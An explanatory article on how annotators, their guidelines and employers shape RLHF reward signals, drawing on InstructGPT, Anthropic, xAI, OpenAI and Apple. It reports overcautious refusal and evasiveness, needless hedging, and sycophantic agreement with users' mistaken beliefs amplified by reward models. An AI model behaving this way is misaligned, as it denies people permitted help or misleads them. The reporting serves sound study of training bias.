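# How annotators and their employers shape the reward signal in commercial language model training

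## How a paid judgement becomes a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. A company first trains the model to predict text, using a very large body of writing, until it can continue almost any passage plausibly. This base model may well continue a question with more questions instead of an answer. To turn it into an assistant, the company pays people to compare the model's answers, then trains it towards the ones they preferred. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were all made with this kind of training.

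Annotators, whom companies also call labelers, raters, contractors or tutors, compare the answers. For training purposes, their employer is the AI company that commissions the work, even when another firm signs their contracts, because the AI company writes the guidelines on which answers annotators should prefer. A finished assistant can therefore reflect what annotators think, what their employer told them to reward, or both, and it is hard to tell from the product how much each contributed.

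### From a comparison to a trained assistant

Before any annotator sees an answer, the employer decides what the model should be good at, picks the prompts, designs the task, recruits annotators and writes the guidelines. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) sets out these stages and searches the public documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba for information on each. The companies mostly disclose what form the annotation takes. They disclose the least about the stages where the employer has the most control, saying little about how they select and train annotators and often leaving unclear who chose the objectives.

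Usually some annotators first write good answers, and the employer trains the base model to imitate those answers. Later training starts from the resulting model. Annotators then read a prompt with two or more of the model's answers and choose the best one. Each choice is a preference label, which records which answer the annotator preferred but not why. Rankings produce labels faster. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, describes having annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise labels.

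The employer uses the labels to train a reward model, which is typically a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for any prompt and answer. Training adjusts the model until the answers that annotators preferred get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. It can then score answers that no annotator has read, which is its purpose, since human judgements are slow and expensive.

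In the last step, the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Annotators have no part in this step. Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model on labels for about 33,000 prompts, then ran the last step on about 31,000 prompts without any human labels. This step trains the assistant toward whatever the reward model has learned to score highly, including things nobody intended.

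Employers limit how far training changes the assistant by adding a penalty that grows as its answers drift from those of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions, measures this drift. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only on answers like those it was fitted on, and without a penalty the assistant may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

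A popular variant from the same paper, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. It has the same optimum, so a bias in the labels can affect the assistant here too.

### The arithmetic of a vote

The usual bridge from labels to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for pairwise comparisons:

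P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it.

A companion formula describes the assistant that would come out of perfect training against those scores. For each possible answer to a given prompt,

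trained probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty on drift. The sign ∝ means "proportional to": after the multiplication, all the probabilities shrink or grow together until they add up to one. A large β makes drift expensive and keeps the assistant close to where it started. A small β lets the scores dominate.

Suppose 100 annotators compare answers A and B, and 70 prefer A. The reward model fits this vote exactly when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 0.7, which gives a reward gap of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Suppose also that the starting model produces only these two answers, equally often, and that β is 0.5. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.85/0.5), or about 5.4. The trained model therefore gives A 84% of the time, although only 70% of annotators preferred it.

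So training has amplified the majority, though how much depends on β, which the employer sets. At β = 1 the assistant would reproduce the vote and give A 70% of the time. At β = 2 it would give A only 60% of the time, which understates the majority. As β approaches zero, the assistant concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could produce, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment of deep learning theory. In the two-answer example, even a vote of 51 to 49 would then lead the assistant to give the majority's answer almost every time.

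The result also depends on the starting model. If that model had given A only one time in ten, the same 70 votes and the same β would raise A's probability to about 38%, and the assistant would still mostly give the answer that most annotators rejected. An answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever its score.

These figures describe an idealized case. Real training only approximates the optimum, and a real assistant chooses among an enormous number of possible answers. An employer would also rarely buy a hundred labels for one pair. A pair may have only one, so the reward model has to combine information from thousands of similar cases. The example therefore shows the direction of the effect much more reliably than its size.

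### Random error and shared bias

Suppose a fifth of the 100 labels are random because some annotators were tired or clicked through. The 80 careful labels split 56 to 24 and the 20 careless ones split 10 to 10, so A gets 66 votes. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66 (the match with 66 votes is a coincidence). At β = 0.5, the assistant still favours A, but gives it 79% of the time instead of 84%.

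A would still win if the labels were much noisier. If each label has an independent chance e of being reversed, the majority's expected lead over 50% is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so the expected majority switches sides only if e exceeds one half. If a fifth of labels are chosen at random, one in ten is reversed on average, because half of the random labels are right by chance. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20% of labels reversed. At 20%, A would keep 62 votes and the assistant would give it 73% of the time.

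Experiments support the arithmetic. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels at random in several preference datasets and found the resulting reward models fairly robust. The reversals mainly lowered the models' confidence, as one would expect if the gaps between the answers' scores shrink but their order stays the same. On one dataset, UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels brought the reward model's predicted probabilities closer to its actual accuracy.

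Suppose the annotators are as careful as before, but the employer's new guidelines say that answers should be short. A is the longer answer, so 30 of the 70 people who preferred it switch to B. The vote is now 40 to 60, the reward gap is ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and at β = 0.5 the assistant gives A about 31% of the time. Nobody has made a mistake, so hiring another thousand annotators under the same guidelines would only measure the 40% more precisely.

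| Case | Votes for A, of 100 | Reward gap | A's share, β = 1 | A's share, β = 0.5 | A's share, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original vote | 70 | 0.85 | 70% | 84% | 97% |
| A fifth of labels random | 66 | 0.66 | 66% | 79% | 93% |
| New guideline | 40 | −0.41 | 40% | 31% | 16% |

A bias shared by annotators can reverse a preference, whereas random error weakens it. The bias can come from the annotators themselves as well as from their employer. If the guidelines had stayed the same but a new pool of annotators disliked long answers, the vote could have been the same 40 to 60, which would have produced an identical reward model. Researchers can't separate the two influences from the labels alone. They also need evidence such as the text of the guidelines, or a comparison of different annotators working under the same guidelines.

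Even a small shared bias can also affect the reward signal. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes a case where a fifth of the labels come from annotators under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to prefer a certain kind of answer. An even vote becomes 53 to 47, a reward gap of 0.12. By the formula above, that three-point shift would grow to six points at β = 0.5 and 27 points at β = 0.1. It is unknown whether strain shifts preference labels in this way. The paper offers a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, and its evidence on working conditions comes mostly from content moderation. But the same arithmetic applies to any bias that annotators share, whatever its cause.

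According to the same paper, people who work for the same firm on the same material tend to err together. With plausible-looking but invented figures (groups of 200, a correlation of 0.1), the average judgement of 1,000 annotators is only about as precise as that of 48 independent judges. This correlation reduces precision but does not create the bias, which would be just as large if everyone worked alone. The agreement rate, the standard check on quality, does not remove the problem either, since a shared leaning makes annotators agree with one another.

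Real labels are messier than either pure case. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that disagreement concentrates on complex or ambiguous prompts, so errors depend on content. On contested questions, some of what an employer dismisses as noise may reflect annotators' leanings.

Experimental evidence suggests that the sign of the reward gap matters, as the formula implies. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied the tendency of assistants to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They took factual questions in which the user suggests or presses for a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several answers from an assistant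 and kept the highest-scoring one, which imitates the pressure of training without retraining anything. As they sampled more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. The experiment supports the last step, from score to behaviour, but doesn't test the earlier step, from annotators' bias to score. For that step, Shapira and colleagues have a mathematical proof under idealised conditions, including unlimited data.

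### From AI company to supplier to annotator

The people whose votes go into these formulas rarely work for the AI company directly. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally* (Silva, 2026) uses public sources to trace the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The investigation, done for SOMO, a Dutch organisation that researches multinational companies, found that the five use at least 30 suppliers, and that Amazon alone appears to use 18. Suppliers such as Appen and TELUS Digital typically employ or contract workers to deliver a service. Others, such as Scale AI and Mercor, run platforms where large pools of online workers take on tasks or projects. The count covers all kinds of data work, so not every supplier handles preference labels. It is also probably incomplete, because Amazon, Google and Meta refused in 2025 to disclose which annotation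 services they used. The investigation does not cover OpenAI or Anthropic, but both have been customers of Surge AI, another large supplier.

Annotators at the bottom of this chain receive guidelines and money and return labels. On the platforms Silva describes, workers are paid per task, and only if the client judges the work satisfactory. She studies labour conditions and does not examine the labels, but this rule gives annotators a reason to choose the answer the client will approve over the one that seems better to them. Where the two differ, the label will tend to reflect the employer's view.

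Suppliers can do little to resist their clients, since a single client can account for 14 to 48% of a supplier's revenue. Google provided about 30% of Appen's revenue when it announced in 2024 that it was ending their contract. A year earlier, US workers training Google's model through Appen had won a rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google gave efficiency as its reason and said that the work would go to new suppliers. A switch like this can change which annotators produce the reward signal while the guidelines stay the same. When Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49% of Scale AI, Google moved to leave Scale too, reportedly to keep Meta from seeing its priorities and data, which suggests that annotation orders reveal a good deal about what a company wants its models to become.

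### Where influence can enter

The employer influences every step described below. Annotators' own views enter through the labels, where the guidelines and checks leave the decision to them.

- By choosing the annotators, or by using a language model to give some of the scores in their place, the employer decides whose leanings the reward signal can contain.
- Through the guidelines it can move a whole pool of annotators at once, as in the vote that fell from 70 to 40.
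- Through pay and checking it favours labels that match its expectations, and annotators who want the next task have reason to anticipate the reviewer.
- The base model determines which answers are available to compare and how probable each of them is before the scores take effect.
- Aggregation turns a divided vote into one score, which may serve some annotators badly when groups among them want different things.

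## InstructGPT: about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, that the company trained on preference labels to follow instructions. No other commercial case has a better public record of who the annotators were and what their employer asked of them. Ouyang and colleagues published their account in 2022, and OpenAI has replaced the model many times since, so the figures below do not describe the annotators who work on current versions of ChatGPT.

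### Hiring people who agreed with the researchers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and the supplier Scale AI. The same people wrote example answers, ranked the model's answers and did most of the final evaluation.

Candidates for the job flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to cause strong negative feelings, including political content. They also ranked several answers to the same prompt by quality. OpenAI's researchers had done both exercises themselves and measured how often each candidate's choices matched theirs. Candidates then wrote answers to delicate prompts, and the researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7. Finally, OpenAI asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge for sensitive speech, as a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which it could not legally do. The cutoffs were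 75% agreement with the researchers and an average grade of 6, though OpenAI applied them loosely and made the final choice subjectively.

Apart from the self-assessment, every part of the test measured how closely a candidate's judgement matched the researchers', so the employer had influenced the labels before labelling began.

Much less is known about the annotators' backgrounds. OpenAI sent the team a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 people, fewer than half, replied. Among those who gave a nationality, 22% were Filipino and 22% Bangladeshi (four people each), and 17% were American. About three quarters of respondents were under 35, and nearly 90% had a bachelor's or master's degree. OpenAI published no figures on their politics or religion.

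Pairs of annotators on the team chose the same answer about 73% of the time. If 84% of annotators favoured one answer and 16% the other on every comparison, that would produce the same rate (0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73), whether the 16% were careless or had a different view of what a good answer is. Real comparisons vary, with some close to unanimous and others close to even.

To save money, OpenAI had only one annotator label most comparisons, so nobody could tell whether those labels reflected a consensus or a minority view. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this and add that even a well-measured average may be the wrong target, because when a text mainly affects a minority group, that group's labels might deserve more weight.

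### What OpenAI told annotators to reward

The guidelines changed during the project, and the researchers answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. For the training labels, they told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. They reversed the order for the final evaluation, saying that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about. The paper's appendix prints the evaluation guidelines, which are poor evidence of what annotators rewarded in training. Ouyang and colleagues explain that training a model to refuse harmful requests would have required difficult design decisions, which they left for later.

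The finished model usually did what users asked, even when the result could be harmful. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but the researchers report no comparison with a model trained under the opposite priority.

When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately, listed several unknown factors, and only then said that the pumpkin might break. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told annotators to reward epistemic humility, or admitting the limits of what one knows. Annotators would then tend to choose cautious wording, and training would spread it to questions with an obvious answer.

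The researchers who wrote the guideline suspect that it contributed to the model's hedging, but they did not test this. OpenAI could have had annotators compare the same answers under guidelines without that instruction, trained a second model on the new labels and counted the hedges. It's possible that the annotators simply liked cautious answers, or that the model picked up the habit from the example answers they wrote. The researchers also chose the pumpkin prompt by hand to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how often the model hedged.

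### Annotators, researchers and customers

In a section on whom they had aligned the model to, Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned it to the preferences of a particular set of annotators, and they do not claim to have captured human values. They add that the instructions, the employer's identity and the fact that the work was paid all influenced those preferences.

The researchers also name themselves, and by proxy OpenAI, among those whose preferences shaped the model, since they wrote the guidelines and ruled on difficult cases. They add that more study is needed on how different instructions affect the labels and the model.

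OpenAI's customers also had influence through the prompts they sent to its API, the interface that outside developers use to reach a model. While annotators wrote nearly nine tenths of the prompts behind the example answers, customers supplied about 80% of the prompts used to fit the reward model and all the prompts for the last step of training. Customers thus largely determined the tasks the model was trained on, but annotators chose the winning answers, guessing at what a customer had wanted without seeing where the text would appear.

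The customers were also not a representative sample of users. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist that began with its own employees, which biased the group towards people in the company's networks. And a customer may want something its own users don't, such as a model that keeps those users on a platform for as long as possible.

The discussion is unusually frank for a company paper, but it does not specify how much each party contributed, and no one could work that out from the experiments.

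### Tests on annotators left out of training

A model trained on the choices of 40 people might please only those 40. OpenAI checked this in two ways.

OpenAI hired a separate group of annotators through the same suppliers, but did not give them the screening test or use them to produce training data. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the original team, which preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time for the largest models. The separate group agreed with one another 77% of the time, slightly more than the screened team, so annotators do not seem to have needed the screening to agree with one another.

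In the other check, the researchers tested how well reward models predicted the choices of annotators whose labels they had not been trained on. They divided the original, screened team into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels of four, and tested it on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the left-out annotators' choices, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels were in the training data. The small gap suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the team shared, not the quirks of individuals.

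Neither result shows that the model would suit the public. The new annotators came from the same suppliers, so a leaning common among people who do this kind of work in English would appear in both groups. In the reward model test, everyone had also passed the same screening and worked for the same researchers, so leaving out a fifth of the team could not reveal a bias that the whole team shared.

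InstructGPT was also easy to prefer over GPT-3, a base model that often failed to attempt the task. Annotators preferred even an InstructGPT model less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size. People can agree that an answer to their question is better than a list of further questions even if they disagree about issues such as abortion.

Contested prompts were rare. OpenAI tagged about 1% of the reward model's training prompts as asking for a moral judgement and about 8% as asking for an opinion. If the test prompts were similar, a new group of annotators could have disagreed with the original one on every moral question and changed the overall result by at most a percentage point. Ouyang and colleagues call their annotators "clearly not representative" of the people the model would affect, and ask for studies of broader groups and of prompts on which people disagree.

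### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes the looser approach Anthropic took that year. Annotators chatted with a model that offered two answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful of the two. Anthropic largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

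It recruited workers in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and through Upwork. It banned a few for very poor work but did not filter anyone by agreement. Instead, the researchers spot-checked how well people wrote, conjecturing that someone who holds an interesting conversation will also judge answers well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

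Anthropic's review of its most prolific workers found that roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. According to Chalkidis, who surveyed developers' documents, 68% of the annotators in Anthropic's study were white, men and women were about equally represented, about 80% were 45 or younger, and more than 70% had a university degree. All were based in the United States, whereas most of OpenAI's survey respondents were not American. The two companies used quite different groups of people to teach their models to be helpful, though both groups were young and well educated.

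Anthropic's annotators and researchers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. The tasks differed, but that score is well below OpenAI's 75% cutoff for annotators. Low agreement shows that the labels were not copies of the researchers' views, though not that they reflected considered views of the annotators' own.

Anthropic told its annotators that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, which suggests that some did not check the links. An invented link looks convincing to anyone who doesn't click on it, so this is closer to a shared bias than to random error.

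*Constitutional AI*, a follow-up paper from Anthropic, reports that the company's assistant often refused to answer controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The researchers attribute this to their crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive answers to harmful prompts. OpenAI's researchers, by contrast, traced their model's overcautious hedging to their own guideline.

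The employer probably contributed to the evasiveness too. In the harmfulness task, annotators picked the more harmful of two answers, and the other counted as better. An evasive answer is rarely the more harmful one, so it would usually count as better, whatever the annotator thought of its quality. The researchers had already written in the earlier paper that this task design made it difficult to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. So even where the guidelines left the key words open to interpretation, the employer's choice of question favoured some answers over others.

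Anthropic published about 160,000 of these comparisons, and *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports that more than 200 models were trained on them. Meta included them in the data for Llama 2's reward models, and researchers have since used them to study the effects of combining labels collected under different instructions.

### Extension, evidence and authority

OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, treated disagreement with its researchers as a reason not to hire an annotator. Which company was right depends on what annotators are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles.

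Suppose an annotator has to judge whether an answer is harmful. As an extension of the designers, she applies their idea of harm to a case they have no time to look at. As a source of evidence, she tells them something they may not know, either a fact about the harm or what her community would consider harmful. As an authority, she helps decide what the model may do as a member of a group that represents the public. The designers then have a reason to accept the group's decision because of who its members are, even if they think it is mistaken.

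Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement among annotators means | If designers dislike the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Error | They may overrule it |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Mostly error | They have reason to change their minds |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Part of the finding | They have reason to change their minds |
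| Authority | A random or representative sample of the public | A dispute to settle by a fair rule | They have reason to comply |

Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension. He mainly quotes OpenAI's researchers writing that they are aligning the model to their own preferences. That sentence is one item in a list that begins with the annotators and goes on to the customers, so it supports him less than he suggests. The screening supports him better, because a company that selects people for matching its own rankings is plainly looking for stand-ins. He classifies Anthropic's study as evidence, because Anthropic left the concepts open and chose people for the quality of their thinking.

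He finds neither programme fully consistent. OpenAI's self-assessment question makes sense only if annotators know things about sensitive speech that the researchers don't. Anthropic discussed hard cases with its annotators on Slack, which diluted the independent judgement it had set out to collect. He also argues that OpenAI's instruction to make sure answers are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" leaves annotators unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own. All 19 respondents to OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear. This is some evidence against his argument about the instructions, although people can find a task clear and still understand it differently from one another.

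According to Coyne, extension and authority cannot be combined. In an invented example, 60 of 100 people drawn at random from the public consider a joke offensive, and the researchers side with the other 40. If the researchers screen candidates on jokes like this one and keep only those who agree with them, the 40 remaining annotators will agree perfectly, but the majority view will have been excluded before labelling begins. Real screening is less strict, since a candidate could disagree with OpenAI's researchers on a quarter of the items and still pass. But it still favours people who agree with the researchers, and the effect is strongest on sensitive content, where the public's views are most likely to differ from those of an AI company's staff.

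Coyne argues that paid annotators could have authority over the company that pays them, because organisations do delegate power in this way, as when a government sets up an independent agency and then does not interfere with it. The company would have to choose annotators by lot or as a representative sample, and then leave them alone. OpenAI selected them for agreement, revised their guidelines and ruled on their difficult cases. That is a reasonable way to get consistent labels, and Ouyang and colleagues do not claim that it gave the public a say.

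Coyne calls it misattribution when a company describes one role for its annotators and uses them in another. If a company presents its model as reflecting the judgement of experts or the public, but screens and corrects annotators until they match its own view, some of the responsibility for a harmful answer appears to pass to the annotators, even though the company has kept control and should keep the responsibility. Coyne accuses no particular company of this. In the documents Chalkidis surveyed, most developers don't claim to represent human values. Anthropic and Alibaba do, though Anthropic bases its claim mainly on written principles, not on its annotators.

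Coyne thinks extension is sometimes appropriate. He would let designers decide on a model's tone, ask people with relevant knowledge about facts, and reserve authority for questions such as whether a model should take a position on a political controversy. That would mean recruiting and instructing annotators separately for each kind of question, whereas OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors handled all three kinds together.

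### What developers have disclosed since

Anyone applying Coyne's test to a current model would need its screening criteria and guidelines, which companies have largely stopped publishing. Chalkidis graded the documentation for each version of the six model families on how fully it answers ten questions about alignment. Nearly all the detailed answers come from 2022 and 2023.

From the GPT-4 report onward, OpenAI has published nothing about how it hires or selects annotators, or how they should rank helpfulness against harmlessness when the two conflict. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, Anthropic states that it works with several data work platforms that recruit and manage workers, whose tasks include choosing preferred answers. It gives no numbers or demographics for these workers.

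Meta described a screening process for Llama 2 that tested, among other things, whether candidates' judgements matched its guidelines on sensitive topics. This sounds much like OpenAI's test, but Meta was describing how it screened people who wrote example answers, and didn't say whether it also screened those who compared answers this way. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons but didn't disclose how many people made them. Google says it considers diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data projects, but doesn't say which. Chalkidis found nothing about how annotators were selected for Google's open Gemma models or Alibaba's Qwen.

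Trade secrecy is an obvious explanation, but Chalkidis also suggests less deliberate ones. Companies now devote their reports to new capabilities and may have changed little about human annotation that seemed worth reporting. They have also moved towards AI feedback and other machine-generated data, and Meta reported that most of its training data for Llama 3 came from models. His survey, last updated in September 2025, found that the latest reports from OpenAI and Anthropic did not explain whether or how the companies still used human labels.

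## xAI's instructions to the annotators of Grok

Developers have largely stopped publishing their annotator guidelines, so much of what the public knows about recent guidelines comes from leaks. One of the most detailed leaks on political subjects concerns Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Users can talk to Grok on its website or tag it in a public post on X, Musk's social network. xAI calls its annotators "AI tutors". In February 2025 Business Insider described the tutors' guidelines, drawing on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former employees. xAI did not comment.

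### What the documents contain

xAI gave tutors ten principles for rating Grok's answers, along with sample answers, some marked as models to follow and others as violations. It also told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". On neutrality, as CBS News recounts, xAI wanted Grok not to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias", but also not to claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not.

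To apply that second rule, a tutor must know which debates have two sides, and xAI gave some guidance on this. Built In's *Everything You Need to Know About xAI, the Company Behind Grok* reports that xAI told reviewers to challenge Grok's responses on feminism, socialism and other progressive topics. *Grok AI*, a summary of the leak in the newsletter The Pratt Perspective, reports that xAI also listed racism, Islamophobia and antisemitism as "social phobias" that Grok should avoid unless prompted.

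A rule about when to raise a topic can affect answers that contain no opinion. Suppose a user asks why a city's neighbourhoods differ so much in wealth. One answer covers house prices and transport, and the other adds a history of racist lending. A tutor who finds the second answer more informative still has a reason to choose the first, because the user never mentioned racism. After enough labels like this, the assistant would tend to leave racism out, and a user reading a single answer would have no way of noticing the omission.

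### Two sample answers

One of the samples concerns racism against white people. When a user asks whether it exists, Grok's answer should be "a hard yes".

A tutor might compare two answers to this question. The first is a plain yes. The second agrees that anyone can be the target of racial prejudice, then adds that some scholars use "racism" only for discrimination backed by institutions. Tutors might well disagree about which is better without the sample, but with it they only have to recognise which is closer to a hard yes.

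In an invented example, 45 of 100 tutors would have chosen the plain answer on their own, and the sample raises this to 95. The reward gap in favour of the plain answer rises from −0.20 to 2.94. If the starting model gives both answers equally often and β is 0.5, the trained assistant gives the plain one 99.7% of the time, compared with 40% without the sample. The 95 votes would contain almost no information about what the tutors themselves think of the question. Real tutors may not follow instructions so closely.

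The prescribed answer may still be correct. If racism means prejudice on grounds of race, "yes" is correct, and the second answer might be the kind of false balance that xAI wanted to avoid. People who disagree about this question mostly disagree about how to define racism, and xAI settled the definition for every tutor.

In the other sample, xAI marked answers in favour of diversity as potential violations. A tutor who sees one answer praising a company's diversity programme and another describing it neutrally should reject the praise, however well written it is. If both answers are neutral, she is free to choose, so her own judgement still affects the reward signal, but only among answers that xAI has not ruled out. The word "potential" may also let her accept a favourable answer in some cases, for instance when a user has explicitly asked for the case in favour.

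In both samples the tutor is an extension of the company, in Coyne's sense.

### What workers alleged and how xAI defends its aims

The documents are evidence of what xAI told tutors to do. The claims about xAI's aims come from workers, who disagreed. One thought the general idea was to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Bloomberg Opinion columnist Dave Lee repeats this remark in arguing that a chatbot can be non-woke or truthful but not both. Another worker claimed that training for new tutors filtered out people with left-leaning views. A third called the job normal for the industry.

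The claim about filtering is the most important, if true, because xAI would have influenced the labels both by choosing the annotators and by instructing them. OpenAI did much the same when it screened InstructGPT's annotators for agreement with its researchers. But the only evidence for the claim is one worker's account. Tutors who disliked the guidelines may also have left on their own, which would have changed the pool without any decision by xAI.

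xAI's public position is that it is pursuing truth. Built In quotes Musk as wanting "an absolute focus on truth, whether politically correct or not". In 2026 an xAI spokesperson told Fox News that Grok 4.20 was the only "non-woke" AI in existence and that the "woke mind virus" had lobotomized its rivals.

The language is overheated, but there is evidence for the premise that rival chatbots lean left. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites one study that placed 25 of 26 models in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass, a popular online questionnaire. It also cites one in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums, so the size of the bias depends a good deal on how researchers measure it.

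If the base model leans left, guidelines that favour the right could bring the assistant closer to the centre, so it would be unfair to judge the guidelines without looking at the model they correct. But the warnings that reached the press are about progressive bias, not conservative bias, and tutors who follow them have no instruction to stop once Grok is balanced.

### Guidelines at OpenAI, Apple and Surge AI

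xAI is not unusual in telling annotators how to treat political answers. In OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023), the company explained how its reviewers, as it called them, rated ChatGPT's answers, and published the part of their guidelines that dealt with controversial topics. Some of its guidance was as general as "avoid taking a position on controversial topics". OpenAI met reviewers every week to discuss their questions, and told them not to favour any political group.

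These guidelines also determine labels in advance. An annotator comparing an answer that argues against abortion with one that describes several viewpoints should choose the second, even if she agrees with the first. OpenAI had also decided which subjects were open to argument. Kopytoff (2023), in *'I can't answer that'*, reports that ChatGPT could provide an argument for using more fossil fuels, but could only describe arguments that people and movements in history had made about genocide or terrorist attacks.

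Under OpenAI's rule, an answer that praises diversity programmes and an answer that condemns them should both lose to a neutral one. The leaked xAI sample penalises the praise, but accounts of the leak mention no penalty for the condemnation. However, Business Insider reported on material that xAI had meant to keep internal, while OpenAI chose which instructions to publish, and its unpublished ones might look less even-handed.

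A year later OpenAI published the *Model Spec* (2024), a first draft of its rules for model behaviour, and said it intended researchers and annotators to use it as guidelines. OpenAI had not yet used the rules in that form, but outsiders could at least read what it planned to reward.

Apple's case is closer to xAI's because it also became public through a leak. In 2025 Politico obtained two versions of the guidelines for about 200 annotators who worked on Apple's models in Barcelona for Transperfect, a supplier. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple denies Politico report on AI guideline changes*, Apple issued the newer version in March 2025, after Donald Trump returned to office. The new guidelines dropped sections on "intolerance" and "systemic racism", and added vaccines, elections and diversity policies to a list of sensitive topics. They also covered questions about Trump in more detail, without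 changing how the model should ultimately treat him.

Apple called the claim that it had shifted its policy completely false, but didn't deny the individual edits. Transperfect's co-chief executive said the firm had received more than 70 updates in a year, none of which changed any policy. AppleInsider also treats the episode as a routine update that Politico turned into a political story. Both sides could be right about the facts, since removing a section on systemic racism can change which answer an annotator chooses even if nobody regards it as a change of policy. It is less clear how far such choices affect Apple's models, because Apple says it trains its own models and uses outside firms to evaluate them, and ratings collected for evaluation don't necessarily enter the reward signal.

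Companies that supply annotators also write guidelines. Futurism recounts that the magazine Inc. uncovered Surge AI's safety guidelines, last updated in July 2024, which had sections on hate speech, violence and medical advice. Surge recruits annotators for work on commercial models through a subsidiary, DataAnnotation.Tech. If its clients accept Surge's rules instead of writing their own, several competing assistants could end up with the same bias without any of the AI companies having chosen it.

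### How Grok's political answers moved

The best-known measurement of Grok's politics is a New York Times analysis from 2025. Using xAI's API, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They recreated Grok's earlier behaviour by adding the system prompts xAI had used on different dates. A system prompt is a standing instruction that a company places before every conversation, and changing it requires no training.

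According to the Times passage quoted by FlowingData (2025), xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions by 11 July, particularly those about government and the economy. But the updates had moved its answers to the left on about a third of the questions, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

Some of the shifts followed complaints from Musk. In May, Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In June, Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" for telling a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that by 6 July the system prompt told Grok to be politically incorrect, and that under this prompt it answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents. Another time,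 Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, according to WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025). One night is probably too short to collect new labels, fit a reward model and retrain an assistant.

The Times therefore mostly measured the effect of system prompts. To the extent that the underlying model stayed the same, the tutors' labels did too, so those labels cannot explain why the answers differed.

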